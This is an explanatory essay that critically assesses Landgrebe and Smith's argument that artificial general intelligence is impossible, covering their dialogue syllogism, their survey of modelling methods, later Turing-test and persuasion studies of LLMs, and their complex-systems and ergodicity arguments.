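# Landgrebe and Smith's argument that artificial general intelligence is impossible

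## What the paper claims and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine that is at least as intelligent as humans, or that copes with the problems of the human world about as well as they do. In 2019 Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, posted *There is no general AI*, a paper claiming that no such machine can ever exist. They argue that no mathematical model can capture human conversation, that a computer can do only what some model describes, and that a machine unable to converse as people do would not have general intelligence.

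Landgrebe and Smith's book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), which expands the paper's case, distinguishes three kinds of impossibility. Something is technically impossible if nobody can do it with today's technology; their example is controlled nuclear fusion that gives out more energy than it takes in. It is physically impossible if it would break a law of physics. It is mathematically impossible if no solution exists, whatever the hardware or data. For instance, no algorithm can tell for every computer program whether that program will ever stop running. Landgrebe and Smith place AGI in this last group, so their argument has to meet a high standard, since the result about stopping programs is a proved theorem.

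The argument is about Turing machines. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical description of a computer, and it manipulates symbols by following a finite set of rules. It can compute anything an ordinary computer can, so a limit on Turing machines is a limit on all software. This lets Landgrebe and Smith make claims about every future AI without knowing how it will work.

A mathematical model is a set of equations or an algorithm that describes, explains or predicts how something behaves. Landgrebe and Smith use the spam filter as an example. People sort their email, which produces pairs of messages and labels. A training procedure turns these pairs into one enormous equation, which can sort new mail as long as it resembles the old. A large language model (LLM), the basis of today's chatbots, is also a trained model. It is a neural network that developers train on very large bodies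 of text to predict what comes next. LLMs were still new in 2019. GPT-2, the one Landgrebe and Smith discuss, correctly answered 4.1% of the questions in the question-answering test they cite, and the conversation machines they had in mind were Siri, Alexa and Microsoft's XiaoIce.

### The authors and the versions

Landgrebe has a medical degree and a doctorate in biochemistry (Simon 2023), and founded the German company Cognotekt, which has supplied AI systems for insurance claims and medical billing since 2013. Smith teaches at the University at Buffalo and works on ontology, the study of what kinds of things there are, which is also used to design shared categories for scientific data. Neither is hostile to AI as such. In the paper, they recommend "narrow" AI, meaning systems for restricted tasks, and describe one of their own that checks repair bills for car glass.

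The first version of the paper, dated June 14, 2019, had the subtitle "Why Turing machines cannot pass the Turing test". Alan Turing proposed that test in 1950. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if an average interrogator has no more than a 70% chance of telling which is which after five minutes. Landgrebe and Smith thought these numbers were arbitrary and proposed a "strong Turing test" instead. The conversation is spoken, the machine sees the interrogator, and a session lasts four to six hours, which they say was the typical length of an interrogation segment by one officer of the Stasi, the East German secret police. Although the subtitle suggests otherwise, a machine could therefore pass Turing's test and still fail theirs.

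In November 2019, Landgrebe and Smith revised the paper, gave it its present title, "There is no Artificial General Intelligence", and made dialogue itself the subject instead of Turing's game. In a footnote, they promised a separate article in the journal *Grazer Philosophische Studien* on a more realistic Turing test, but PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists no such article among Landgrebe's publications.

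The paper seems never to have appeared in a journal. PhilPeople lists no journal for it, and PhilArchive, a repository of philosophy papers, gives only the preprint server arXiv and the date 2020. It is easy to confuse with two related works. "Making AI Meaningful Again", published in the journal *Synthese*, is sceptical of the enthusiasm for deep neural networks, and the paper's June text presents itself as a complement to that article. "An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence", which PhilArchive lists as a 2021 preprint, starts from thermodynamics and definitions of intelligence. When Landgrebe and Smith defended their position in October 2026, in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, they referred readers to the *Synthese* article for their argument about language, not to this paper.

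### The syllogism

The June version condenses the argument to three steps: there can be no mathematical models for the type of behaviour that human dialogue illustrates, so no computer programs can implement such models, so there can be no general AI.

As it stands, the last line does not follow. Someone could accept that no program will ever converse like a person and still expect a program to do physics, manage a supply chain and design its own successor. The missing link appears elsewhere in the June text, in a parenthesis, where the authors remark that a machine which cannot conduct a convincing dialogue does not have general AI. The revision brings the link into the open and defends it, and the syllogism then has four steps. Paraphrased, with the premises first:

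1. Premise: a machine with AGI would have to master human dialogue.
2. Premise: no mathematical model of human dialogue is possible.
3. Inference: so no computer program can master human dialogue.
4. Inference: so no computer can have AGI.

The step from models to programs relies on a view of computers that Landgrebe and Smith take from Ada Lovelace. She wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". On this view, a machine acquires intentions or conversational skill only if somebody first works out a model of them, and the hope that such things will emerge by themselves once computers are big enough is "magical thinking". Landgrebe and Smith allow exceptions, such as programs that learn a game by playing it millions of times and find strategies that nobody gave them. Much of the argument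 depends on how far such exceptions extend.

The conclusion is also limited to engineered computers and does not rule out non-human minds in general. Landgrebe and Smith say that any entity with real intentions, and with some counterpart to the inherited changes that shaped our ancestors over about three million years, could evolve to hold convincing conversations, given enough time and environmental pressure. It would not need DNA or neurons.

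Most of the paper defends the premise that dialogue resists modelling because it is so varied and each turn depends on shifting intentions and contexts. It gives far less space to the premise that AGI requires dialogue, though the conclusion depends equally on both.

### Does general intelligence require conversation?

A condition is sufficient for something if its presence guarantees the thing, and necessary if the thing cannot exist without it. AI researchers have often treated convincing conversation as sufficient for general intelligence, roughly as Turing did, but Landgrebe and Smith's argument requires it to be necessary.

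Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, who edited a 2007 volume called *Artificial General Intelligence*, had explicitly denied that a machine must be able to converse to be generally intelligent, though they thought that conversing convincingly was sufficient. (They were optimistic about AGI and described it as "merely an engineering problem", though a very difficult one.) Landgrebe and Smith reply that Pennachin and Goertzel define intelligence so broadly that a nematode would qualify. Nematodes are roundworms, and the best-studied species has about 300 nerve cells. If the definition includes them, it no longer describes what anyone hoped to build.

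The nematode example is a fair objection to the definition, but it does not establish Landgrebe and Smith's own premise that general intelligence requires dialogue. A chimpanzee falls somewhere between a worm and a good conversationalist, as would a machine that proved theorems and ran a laboratory but was very bad at small talk. A definition could easily exclude the worm and include the machine. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that any definition strict enough to exclude nematodes also requires dialogue.

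The positive case concerns what people want an AGI to do. Landgrebe and Smith divide work into physical, intellectual and communicative work, and a machine that cannot hold a conversation can do little of the communicative kind. They add that the human intellect expresses itself primarily through language. One of their examples is a robot police officer or paramedic arriving at a traffic accident. It has to understand an unfamiliar situation and find the right words for these particular people, who may be in shock. A canned greeting followed by a request for a driver's license is typically not enough.

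All of this shows that dialogue would be extremely useful to a general machine, but not that a machine must be capable of dialogue to be general. Suppose a machine did the physical and intellectual work and left the communicative work to people. One could reasonably refuse to call it "general", since it would not do one of the three kinds of work. But that is a choice about how to use the word, and the machine would still change the world in many of the ways that people hope for or fear from AGI.

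One can build a better argument for the premise from what Landgrebe and Smith say about conversation. A dialogue can turn to almost any matter in the lives, knowledge and interests of the people in it, so a machine that kept breaking down in open conversation would probably have gaps in its understanding that would also show up in other work. Bad conversation is therefore decent evidence against general intelligence, but an impossibility argument needs there to be no exceptions.

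### Four criteria for a machine's dialogue

The revised paper spells out what a machine would have to do:

- It can keep up a dialogue of any length, and the human partner can pursue whatever he or she wanted from the conversation without the special effort that people make when dealing with a machine.
- It does not merely react, as in a string of questions and answers. Both sides behave as they would in a normal dialogue.
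- The dialogue is spoken.
- The machine sees its human partner, so that it can respond to gestures, facial expressions and bearing as well as words.

These criteria concern only the machine's behaviour, not whether it has an inner life, so people could in principle run the test and get an answer.

The logical role of the four criteria is less clear. Landgrebe and Smith introduce them under a heading about language as a necessary condition, but then say that a machine meeting all four would provide "strong evidence" of AGI, which is much closer to treating them as sufficient. Their syllogism requires the reverse, that a machine failing the criteria cannot have AGI. Read that way, the demands for speech and sight look too strict, because they would exclude deaf people who sign and blind people, whose general intelligence nobody doubts. They could answer that such people bring a whole human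 life to a conversation, which makes up for the missing speech or sight. That seems right, but it implies that the human life is what matters and that speech and sight are incidental.

A bigger problem is how much Landgrebe and Smith include in dialogue ability. They count the full human range of reactions, including misunderstandings, misused words and the slurred speech of someone who has been drinking. It is easy to believe that no machine will meet this standard, but hard to believe that AGI requires it. A robot paramedic, for example, doesn't need to slur its speech. If dialogue ability means only what communicative work demands, it is more believable that AGI requires it, but the claim that no model could achieve it is harder to defend. Landgrebe and Smith themselves think that machine learning could eventually handle stereotypical dialogues such as booking a haircut or a hotel room,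 and they expect automated systems to satisfy a double-digit percentage of customer requests in the medium term. The argument is valid only if "dialogue" means the same thing in both premises, but each premise is most plausible on a different reading.

Landgrebe and Smith could defend the premise that a general AI would converse by appealing to their definition. The June text defines general AI as the ability to emulate the cognitive performance of humans and their "general experiential understanding" of their environments. Humans converse, so a machine that emulated all of this would too, which makes the premise true more or less automatically. But the conclusion then doesn't apply to machines that are general in some other way, and AGI has no settled meaning. The philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, with the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen, have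 argued in *Nature* that by reasonable standards generally intelligent machines already exist, as the philosophy news site Daily Nous reported in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* They are at least partly talking about something different from Landgrebe and Smith.

### From the paper to the book

In their 2022 book, Landgrebe and Smith no longer rest their whole argument on conversation. They argue that AGI could be achieved only by emulating the human brain and nervous system in software, and that these form a kind of complex system that mathematics can model only in part. Three of the thirteen chapters cover language, while others cover social behaviour, ethics and consciousness. They even deny that anyone could engineer a machine with the general cognitive performance of a crow, a claim that cannot depend on the premise about dialogue because crows don't hold conversations.

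The book came out in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, as Janna Hastings points out in *In Our Own Image* (2024), the introduction to a journal issue about the book. In the University at Buffalo's *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe* (2022), Smith said that embarrassing errors had made the convincing outputs of GPT-3, an earlier text generator, look like "clever parlor tricks". The second edition (2025) keeps the core argument and adds material on practical intelligence, the know-how that people use without being conscious of it. By October 2026 Landgrebe and Smith were describing intelligence as the product of a whole human organism in its natural and social environment, with dialogue as one of its capacities.

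## Why the authors think human dialogue cannot be modelled

Landgrebe and Smith describe a dialogue as a process in time. Each utterance depends on what the speakers have already said, on what each of them wants at that moment, and on everything in their lives that shapes how they take the other's words. To reply as a person would, a machine needs a mathematical stand-in for all of this, and they see three insurmountable hurdles:

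- Dialogue does not meet the conditions for applying any known type of mathematical model.
- Conversations vary as much as human culture and behaviour do, so nobody could ever collect enough of them to train a machine.
- Much of what people mean goes unspoken, and a machine cannot fully recover it from the words.

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the problem of unspoken meaning with the sentence "The salmon caught the smelt because it was quick", followed by "But the otter caught it because it was slow". On their reading, the quick animal and the slow animal are both the salmon, which is fast compared with a smelt and slow compared with an otter. They concede that the slow animal might instead be the smelt. A reader needs to know something about how these animals hunt to see why the second sentence begins with "But". Ordinary talk leaves out even more. The linguist Jef Verschueren tried to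 spell out everything conveyed by the question "Go anywhere today?" and had not finished after 15 lines.

A system trained on enough text could learn facts about fish, because they are in books. Landgrebe and Smith's stronger point is that a recording of a conversation contains what Jack said but not how he understood Mary, so the training data always lack a link between one utterance and the next. That is true, but Mary can't observe how Jack understood her either, and has to infer it from his face and his next words. Landgrebe and Smith would answer that she can draw on her own life and intentions. The question is then whether a very large body of text can make up for not having a life, and the missing link in the recordings does not settle that.

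Their argument from variety has a similar weakness. They point out that every combination of words, tone, gesture and setting is a rare event. Even a pause means one thing at a remembrance dinner and another at a cocktail party. They say that YouTube interviews are too stylised to help, and that recordings of people talking to Siri or Alexa are useless because one side is a machine. But this variety would make dialogue impossible to learn only if a learner needed examples close to every situation it will meet. Children hear a finite number of conversations and go on to hold new ones. Counting the possible combinations does not show whether neural networks can do the same.

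### The methods the paper rules out

Landgrebe and Smith base their claim that no known type of model fits human dialogue on a survey of methods. Differential equations, which relate a quantity to the rate at which it changes, work well for heat spreading from a source, where a few variables interact in a regular way. They argue that a conversation has far too many variables, and that nobody knows how to write down the relations between them.

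The alternative is a stochastic model, which describes a process involving chance. Their main example is Brownian motion, the mathematics of a randomly jiggling particle, which financial analysts also use for share prices. If X(t) is the particle's position at time t, the model requires three things:

1. Each change in X is independent of everything that happened before it.
2. The changes are stationary, so that their statistical pattern depends on the length of the interval and not on when it begins.
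3. X(t) follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution with mean 0 and variance t.

(Landgrebe and Smith's formula for the second condition makes X itself stationary. This would contradict the third condition, because a variance of t grows with time, but the slip does not affect their argument.) They argue that dialogue satisfies none of the three conditions. They add that share prices don't either, and that this is why financial models fail when collective decisions depart from the trend.

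Landgrebe and Smith reject hidden Markov models, though these look more promising because they treat visible events as the products of hidden states, much as utterances come from thoughts. Such a model assumes that each hidden state depends only on the one before (the Markov property) and that the probabilities of moving between states stay constant. They argue that dialogue violates both assumptions. They say that adding random noise to differential equations does not help, since the result would have to meet the conditions for both kinds of model.

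Landgrebe and Smith then turn to neural networks. Recurrent networks process a sequence step by step and carry information forward. These networks had forecast road traffic, solar power and electricity use well, which Landgrebe and Smith attribute to repetitive data with little variety and long historical records. Generative adversarial networks pair a network that produces samples with another that classifies them. This works for pictures, but for dialogue the second network would have to distinguish meaningful utterances from meaningless ones. Landgrebe and Smith argue that no training set could cover all the contexts on which meaning depends.

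The last method is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the scores it receives. A Go program can play millions of games against itself and score each one by counting stones and territory. Conversation has no such automatic score. The developers of Microsoft's chatbot XiaoIce rewarded it for the number of turns in a session, and Landgrebe and Smith doubt that the resulting behaviour would impress anyone.

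That was a reasonable objection to XiaoIce, but developers have since partly overcome it. They ask people to compare replies, train a second network to predict these preferences, and use its predictions as the score. The score is imperfect, but nobody has to define a good conversation first. The survey also has no entry for the transformer, the network design behind GPT-2 and the LLMs that followed. GPT-2 appears only later, in a review of results.

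### A reply at round 7 that depends on round 3

Landgrebe and Smith use an imagined dialogue to explain the trouble with the Markov property. At round 7, Mary says something that Jack can answer only by going back to round 3. Going back reminds him of an experience that Mary knows nothing about, and his reply draws on it. The reply makes sense to him but surprises her. They call such a reply "erratic", meaning that nobody can model it as depending on what came just before, and conclude that dialogue lacks the Markov property, which the relevant models assume.

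Jack's reply in the example raises two separate difficulties, because it depends both on something said several rounds earlier and on something nobody said. Only the first, the gap between rounds 3 and 7, concerns the Markov property, and it is easy to handle. Suppose that at round 3 Mary asks for either tea or coffee, with equal probability. They then discuss the weather in the same words either way, and at round 7 she asks Jack to order her drink. A model that receives only round 7 has the same input in both cases, so its guess is right half the time. If the model receives the whole conversation, it can use her choice from round 3 and is always right.

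This conversation lacks the Markov property if the "present state" means only the latest utterance, yet a few lines of code can model it perfectly. It would have the property if the present state included everything said so far.

Language models condition on earlier text in the same way. They assign a probability to a sequence of words w₁ to wₙ as follows, where the vertical bar means "given":

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

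Each word (in practice, often a piece of a word) depends on all the words before it, up to the maximum length of text the model can take in. The formula follows from the rules of probability and holds for any sequence, so it doesn't require dialogue to have the Markov property. Landgrebe and Smith describe GPT-2 as predicting each symbol from those preceding it, but they don't discuss what this means for their objection.

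Dialogue's lack of the Markov property therefore rules out hidden Markov models, but not modelling in general. The formula guarantees that the right probabilities exist, but not that a network can learn them from the available data. So the argument has to rest on the variety of dialogue and on what speakers leave unsaid. Even a complete survey of known methods would not rule out methods that nobody has invented yet.

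### Random events and fitting replies

To explain "erratic", Landgrebe and Smith compare an utterance to an event in radioactive decay, which they call purely random and unrelated to earlier events. Shortly afterwards, they give radioactive decay as an example of something that differential equations describe well. Both statements are right, because events that are individually unpredictable can still be modelled very well. Nobody can predict when a particular nucleus will decay, but if N nuclei remain and each has a probability λ of decaying per unit of time, their number falls on average according to dN/dt = −λN.

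Radioactive decay is also a poor comparison for Jack's reply. A nucleus has the same chance of decaying in the next second however long it has already lasted, so decay has the Markov property. Jack's reply lacks this property because he remembers so much. If utterances were unrelated to what came before them, people couldn't hold conversations either.

A conversation machine needs a reply that fits, and usually many would, just as physicists can simulate decay realistically without knowing which nucleus will decay next. Landgrebe and Smith come close to accepting this when they measure a machine's accuracy by how often its utterances match human expectations. Jack's private memory is an obstacle only if the machine has to say what Jack, with his particular past, would have said, rather than something else that fits. They object that machines have no personal history to draw on, but they also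 mention that engineers could supply one, like an undercover agent's cover story. They doubt that this would be enough for open conversation, but that can be tested.

Imitating a particular person seems harder than passing as an unspecified one. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built an LLM system to impersonate one of themselves, using ten years of personal messages. Friends and colleagues chatted with two anonymous partners and tried to pick out the real author. They chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds against a friend who was also impersonating the author, and chose the author in 13 of 20 rounds against the system. Neither result differs reliably from chance in samples this small. The paper also cites work on "digital twins", models of individuals each built from more than 500 survey answers, whose responses correlated only weakly (0.20) with those of the real people.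 Landgrebe and Smith may well be right that individuals are hard to predict, but their conclusion about dialogue does not follow from that.

### From XiaoIce to controlled tests

In 2019 the practical evidence supported Landgrebe and Smith. The developers of the chatbot XiaoIce reported that it had communicated with over 660 million users and formed long-term relationships with many of them, but Landgrebe and Smith thought any user would immediately notice it was a machine. Chatbots of this kind gave bland, evasive replies such as "I don't know" and grew less coherent as a conversation went on. Landgrebe and Smith argued that this was because the programs copied replies that had followed similar inputs in their training data, without interpreting anything. GPT-2 was good at some basic language tasks, but it scored only 4.1% on answering questions such as which US state has the largest land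 mass.

These results describe the systems of the time. Jones and Bergen (2026) tested more recent ones in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Interrogators exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then said which was the person. An interrogator who couldn't tell would choose the machine half the time. In 1,023 games lasting up to five minutes, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, so they were not just guessing.

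The two LLMs did this well only when instructed to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without this persona, their rates fell to 36% and 38%, so some of their success came from style. But the instructions did not script the conversations, and the models still had to answer whatever the interrogators wrote.

Jones and Bergen repeated the test with fifteen-minute conversations, which had a median of 22 messages. GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa 56%. If these models became as incoherent over time as XiaoIce had, interrogators should have found them easier to catch. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants judged group discussions instead, and mistook those written by LLMs for human ones in only 39% of cases. Length again had no significant effect.

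A Finnish experiment bears more directly on the supposed shortage of data. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, because models have much less Finnish text to train on and everyday speech differs a lot from the written language. The model wrote its own role instructions, and 36 judges questioned both it and a person in games of 30 to 100 minutes. Seventeen judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Many went wrong by treating colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. The sample is small, and the judges asked only about five questions each on average, so the games involved little conversation despite their length. Still, the model achieved this result with far less relevant data than is available in English.

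An earlier test among rock climbers, which Segersven and Henttonen also describe, gives Landgrebe and Smith some support. The LLM knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about bodily experiences such as fear. Landgrebe and Smith could also object that the interrogators in Jones and Bergen's study were too easy on the machines. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing", and argues that an expert who probes may well detect a machine that an ordinary user accepts. Most of Jones and Bergen's interrogators made small talk, and the few who typed nonsense or tried to override the model's instructions were the most accurate.

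Conversational ability can be measured by persuasion as well as by passing as human. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people to rate their agreement with a policy, had them chat with an AI system or a human persuader, and asked again. The AI systems shifted opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

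The AI outperformed the debaters largely because it wrote faster and at greater length. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to human typing speed and message length, it only tied with debaters whom they had coached for about eight hours on the AI that beat them. But even a tie with coached champions is hard to reconcile with Landgrebe and Smith's view that a machine without intentions has a "massively shallower basis" for choosing what to say. The study also shows that some conversations have a score, since people's ratings before and after the conversation measure how well the persuader did.

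### Length, initiative, speech and sight

Landgrebe and Smith's four criteria require more than these text tests measured: dialogue of any length and without special effort, a machine that does more than react, speech, and sight. Fifteen minutes of free chat is far less than the four to six hours in their strong Turing test, let alone dialogue of any length. Jones and Bergen suggest tests of an hour or more as a next step. Their interrogators always wrote first and everyone sent one message at a time, while the Finnish judges asked questions and received answers. Neither design shows whether a machine can take the initiative as people do in normal dialogue.

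Machines can now converse aloud, so they literally meet the demand for speech, but in one study listeners usually didn't mistake them for people. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded people talking to nine speech systems, typically for 20 to 60 seconds, and asked listeners whether the other speaker was a person. Depending on the system, listeners said yes 7% to 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people in English and 70% in Chinese. The systems came close to human level in coherence and in remembering what had been said, but did badly on rhythm, stress and emotional expression.

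That is almost the opposite of what one would expect from the paper, whose main argument is about meaning and context. However, Li and colleagues removed many human recordings with interruptions because many of the systems could not yet imitate them, and Landgrebe and Smith include people talking over each other among the things they consider impossible to model. The listeners gave their judgements no later than September 2025, so newer systems may do better.

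Some assistants accept live video, but the criterion requires a machine to respond properly to gestures, facial expressions and posture. *AI or Human?* (2025) came closer to testing this by comparing a robot run by an LLM with one run by a human operator in live conversation. The text and speech tests do not measure whether a machine can tell a joke from an insult by looking at the speaker's face.

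### The authors' verdict on ChatGPT

In a 2024 reply to critics of their book, Landgrebe and Smith called ChatGPT narrow AI because it can respond only to prompts that relate to its training material, whereas general AI must cope with novel situations. They compared it to machine translation, which is still narrow even though it covers many languages and subjects. They also said that LLMs don't understand the prompts they receive or the answers they produce, and merely compute the most likely output.

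The demand for novelty concerns performance, so people can test it, and it applies to much more than conversation. The complaint about understanding fits less well with the 2019 paper, in which Landgrebe and Smith put consciousness aside and asked only whether machines "can interpret complex texts and engage in dialogue with humans". They did complain that chatbots interpreted nothing, but to explain observable failures, such as evasive answers and growing incoherence. When the conversation improves, the complaint no longer explains a failure. Either good conversation is possible without understanding, in which case lacking it doesn't prevent machines from mastering dialogue, or good conversation is some evidence of understanding.

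Landgrebe and Smith could reply that imitating conversation in short tests does not amount to mastery, and by their four criteria they would be right. But that reply depends on machines still failing at parts of conversation. The claim that a machine understands nothing, however well it talks, is much closer to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who does not know Chinese gives good answers in it by following rules. In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith said they were going a step further than Searle by denying that a machine could produce the conversation at all.

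## The later argument from complex systems

In their 2022 book, Landgrebe and Smith treat conversation as one case of a more general problem, so their argument does not depend on how well chatbots talk. They argue that engineers need a mathematical model that predicts a system's behaviour in order to emulate it, and that nobody can build one for a complex system such as the brain.

### Logic systems and complex systems

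In the book, a logic system is one whose behaviour people can predict with the equations of physics and the rules of logic. Engineered devices are the standard case, and a few natural systems come close, such as the solar system if one considers only gravity. In their 2024 reply to critics, Landgrebe and Smith said that a nuclear reactor is also a logic system, but becomes a complex system when it gets out of control.

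The book lists seven properties of complex systems, which the philosopher Jonathan Simon summarises in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024):

- Evolutionary change: the system's boundaries shift, and elements or whole kinds of elements come and go.
- Element-dependent interactions: different kinds of elements interact in different ways, as the molecules in a cell do.
- Force overlay: several of the four fundamental physical forces act at once.
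- Non-ergodicity: averages over the system's possible states do not reveal the path it will take.
- Drivenness: an outside source of energy keeps the system from settling into equilibrium.
- Context dependence: the border between the system and its surroundings keeps changing, and so does the range of states it can be in.
- Chaos: small differences at the start can grow into large ones.

According to the book, organisms have all seven properties. In 2024 Landgrebe and Smith added that any one of them is enough to make a system complex.

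Landgrebe and Smith claim that complex systems have no "adequate and synoptic" models. A model is synoptic if people can use it to engineer a system or part of it, or to emulate its behaviour. It is adequate if the resulting device or emulation meets all the requirements set for it. An adequate model can be almost exact or only approximate, as long as its errors don't affect whether those requirements are met. The same model can therefore be adequate for one purpose but not for another.

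Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that "adequate" here means "perfect". Landgrebe and Smith deny this, and their definition supports them. But every model of a brain will contain errors, and the definition requires them to show that no model's errors could ever be small enough for the purpose.

### A gamble that grows on average and ruins most players

The October 2026 essay relies most on non-ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin toss multiplies the player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6.

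The average of the two factors is 1.05, so the mean wealth of all players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times the original stake, a loss of about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949). If everyone starts with $100, the four equally likely results after two rounds are $225, $90, $90 and $36. The mean has risen to $110.25, but three out of four players have lost money.

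After 100 rounds, the mean is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131 times the stake. The typical player wins 50 rounds, loses 50, and ends with 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005 times the stake. Finishing ahead takes at least 56 wins, which only about 14% of players get. A few very lucky players account for the high mean.

Anyone who advised a single player on the basis of the mean would give terrible advice. However, the process has an exact model, which fits on one line:

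Wₜ₊₁ = 1.5 × Wₜ or 0.6 × Wₜ, each with probability ½

Here Wₜ is a player's wealth after t rounds. All the figures above come from this rule, which also gives the probability of every other result. Non-ergodicity means that one kind of average can't replace the other, but it doesn't prevent modelling. If a system needs only one of the seven properties to be complex, as Landgrebe and Smith said in 2024, then the gamble is a complex system with a perfect model.

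They anticipate part of this objection. They write that the example "does not generalise to real complex systems", which lack regularity, meaning recurrent patterns. This is a fair point, because the gamble's rule never changes, while the rules that describe an economy or a conversation may well change. But then the difficulty comes from the changing rules, and the essay's mathematics of ergodicity doesn't show that a model can't keep up with them.

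### Does a shift in the data mean failure?

Landgrebe and Smith connect ergodicity to machine learning through the way developers measure errors. A developer has n examples, each with an input xᵢ and a correct output yᵢ, and trains a model f to make its average error on them small:

(1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The function ℓ measures how far the model's output is from the correct one. The developer wants a small expected error on future cases. The average error over known examples reliably estimates this only if the future cases come from the same distribution, which roughly means that each kind of case turns up as often as before. A difference between the two distributions is called distribution shift. Even without a shift, developers check the model on examples they kept out of the training, in case it has merely memorised the training examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence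 and its environment are non-ergodic, so there will always be a shift, and good test results provide "no guarantee" of future performance.

Non-ergodicity and distribution shift are different, though. Imagine a bag with two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Somebody draws a coin at random and tosses it forever. Any single history settles at 90% or 10% heads, while the average over all histories is 50%, so the process is non-ergodic. But the distribution of histories never changes, and a model trained on many of them could identify the coin from the first few tosses. Landgrebe and Smith would do better to appeal directly to the fact that the world changes. Spammers, for example, keep changing their wording to get past filters.

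The bigger gap in the argument is that a model with no guarantee of working on new data may still work. Landgrebe and Smith's 2019 paper makes the stronger claim that a trained model applied to data from a different distribution "will compute undesired outputs", which isn't true in general. Suppose a program learns to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit from temperatures between 0 and 30 degrees, and then gets only temperatures between 50 and 100. It will get them all right if it has found the rule F = 1.8C + 32, but probably all wrong if it has memorised a table. So the effect of a change in distribution depends on what the model has learned and on what stays the same in the world.

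To prove impossibility, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that every possible learning system makes too many errors after the kinds of shift that a general intelligence must handle. They don't attempt this. People aren't guaranteed to respond well to something new either, yet Landgrebe and Smith write in the essay that the human brain responds adequately "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. If so, at least one physical system copes with distribution shift, and they need a separate reason why a computer could not.

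### What the approximation theorem leaves open

Some defenders of neural networks think the universal approximation theorem, which dates from 1989, is a general answer to Landgrebe and Smith. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region, and any margin of error ε > 0, there is a neural network g with only one layer of units between input and output such that |f(x) − g(x)| < ε everywhere in the region, provided the units' response is not a polynomial. If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, some network can approximate it as closely as anyone likes.

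Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem proves only that such a network exists, not that training on finite data will find it. They also point out that it presupposes a fixed function on a bounded region, while complex systems are open and keep changing. The first reply is clearly right, and it is enough to show that the possibility of AGI does not follow from the theorem.

The point about stability is weaker. A changing situation does not always mean a changing function, because the model can receive the situation as part of its input. For example, the same rule for reading a clock gives the right answer to "What time is it?" even though that answer constantly changes. Landgrebe and Smith also concede that "representational capacity is not the bottleneck". They accept that networks can be rich enough, but claim that nobody can find or even specify the right one. Refuting an argument for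 AGI does not establish that claim.

### No known method or no possible method

Rapaport distinguishes two things that "cannot" might mean when someone says that mathematics cannot model complex systems:

- The "Epistemic Cannot": there are no currently known methods for modelling them.
- The "Logical Cannot": there cannot be any such methods.

The book needs the second, but Rapaport argues that it gives evidence only for the first. Its example of mathematical impossibility is that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will stop, which is proved by showing that assuming such an algorithm exists leads to a contradiction. For complex systems, Landgrebe and Smith instead go through the available kinds of model and explain why each falls short. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, but such a machine would break well-established laws of physics, and Rapaport finds no comparable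 law against AGI.

Rapaport notes that the book's survey recognises only three kinds of logic that a Turing machine can compute, and he names three more. AI researchers at his and Smith's university had worked on one of these, relevance logic, for about 40 years. The omission does not directly weaken the case against AGI, but it is a reason to be careful with a conclusion that depends on the survey being complete.

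The 2019 paper has the same gap. In it, Landgrebe and Smith say that dialogue does not fit any "known type of mathematical model" and that modelling it is out of reach "given our current mathematics". They add in a footnote that present mathematics and theoretical physics offer no other methods. Yet they conclude that there *can* be no models of dialogue, without the qualifiers "known" or "current".

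In their book, Landgrebe and Smith also consider whether future mathematics could model complex systems. They say this would require a discovery more far-reaching than the differential calculus of Newton and Leibniz, and that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg concluded it would never come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority, and adds that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

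In 2024 Landgrebe and Smith answered that the limit lies in human mathematical ability, which probably has a biological basis and extends only to regularities. This might be true, but the book defines mathematical impossibility as holding for reasons of mathematics alone, and explicitly excludes shortcomings in "human brains". A limit on human ability is a biological claim, and nobody has proved where that limit lies. Such a limit also wouldn't automatically apply to models that people find with the help of machines. The October 2026 essay extends it to models built with "optimisation algorithms developed by humans", but doesn't prove that such algorithms have the same limits as the people who wrote them.

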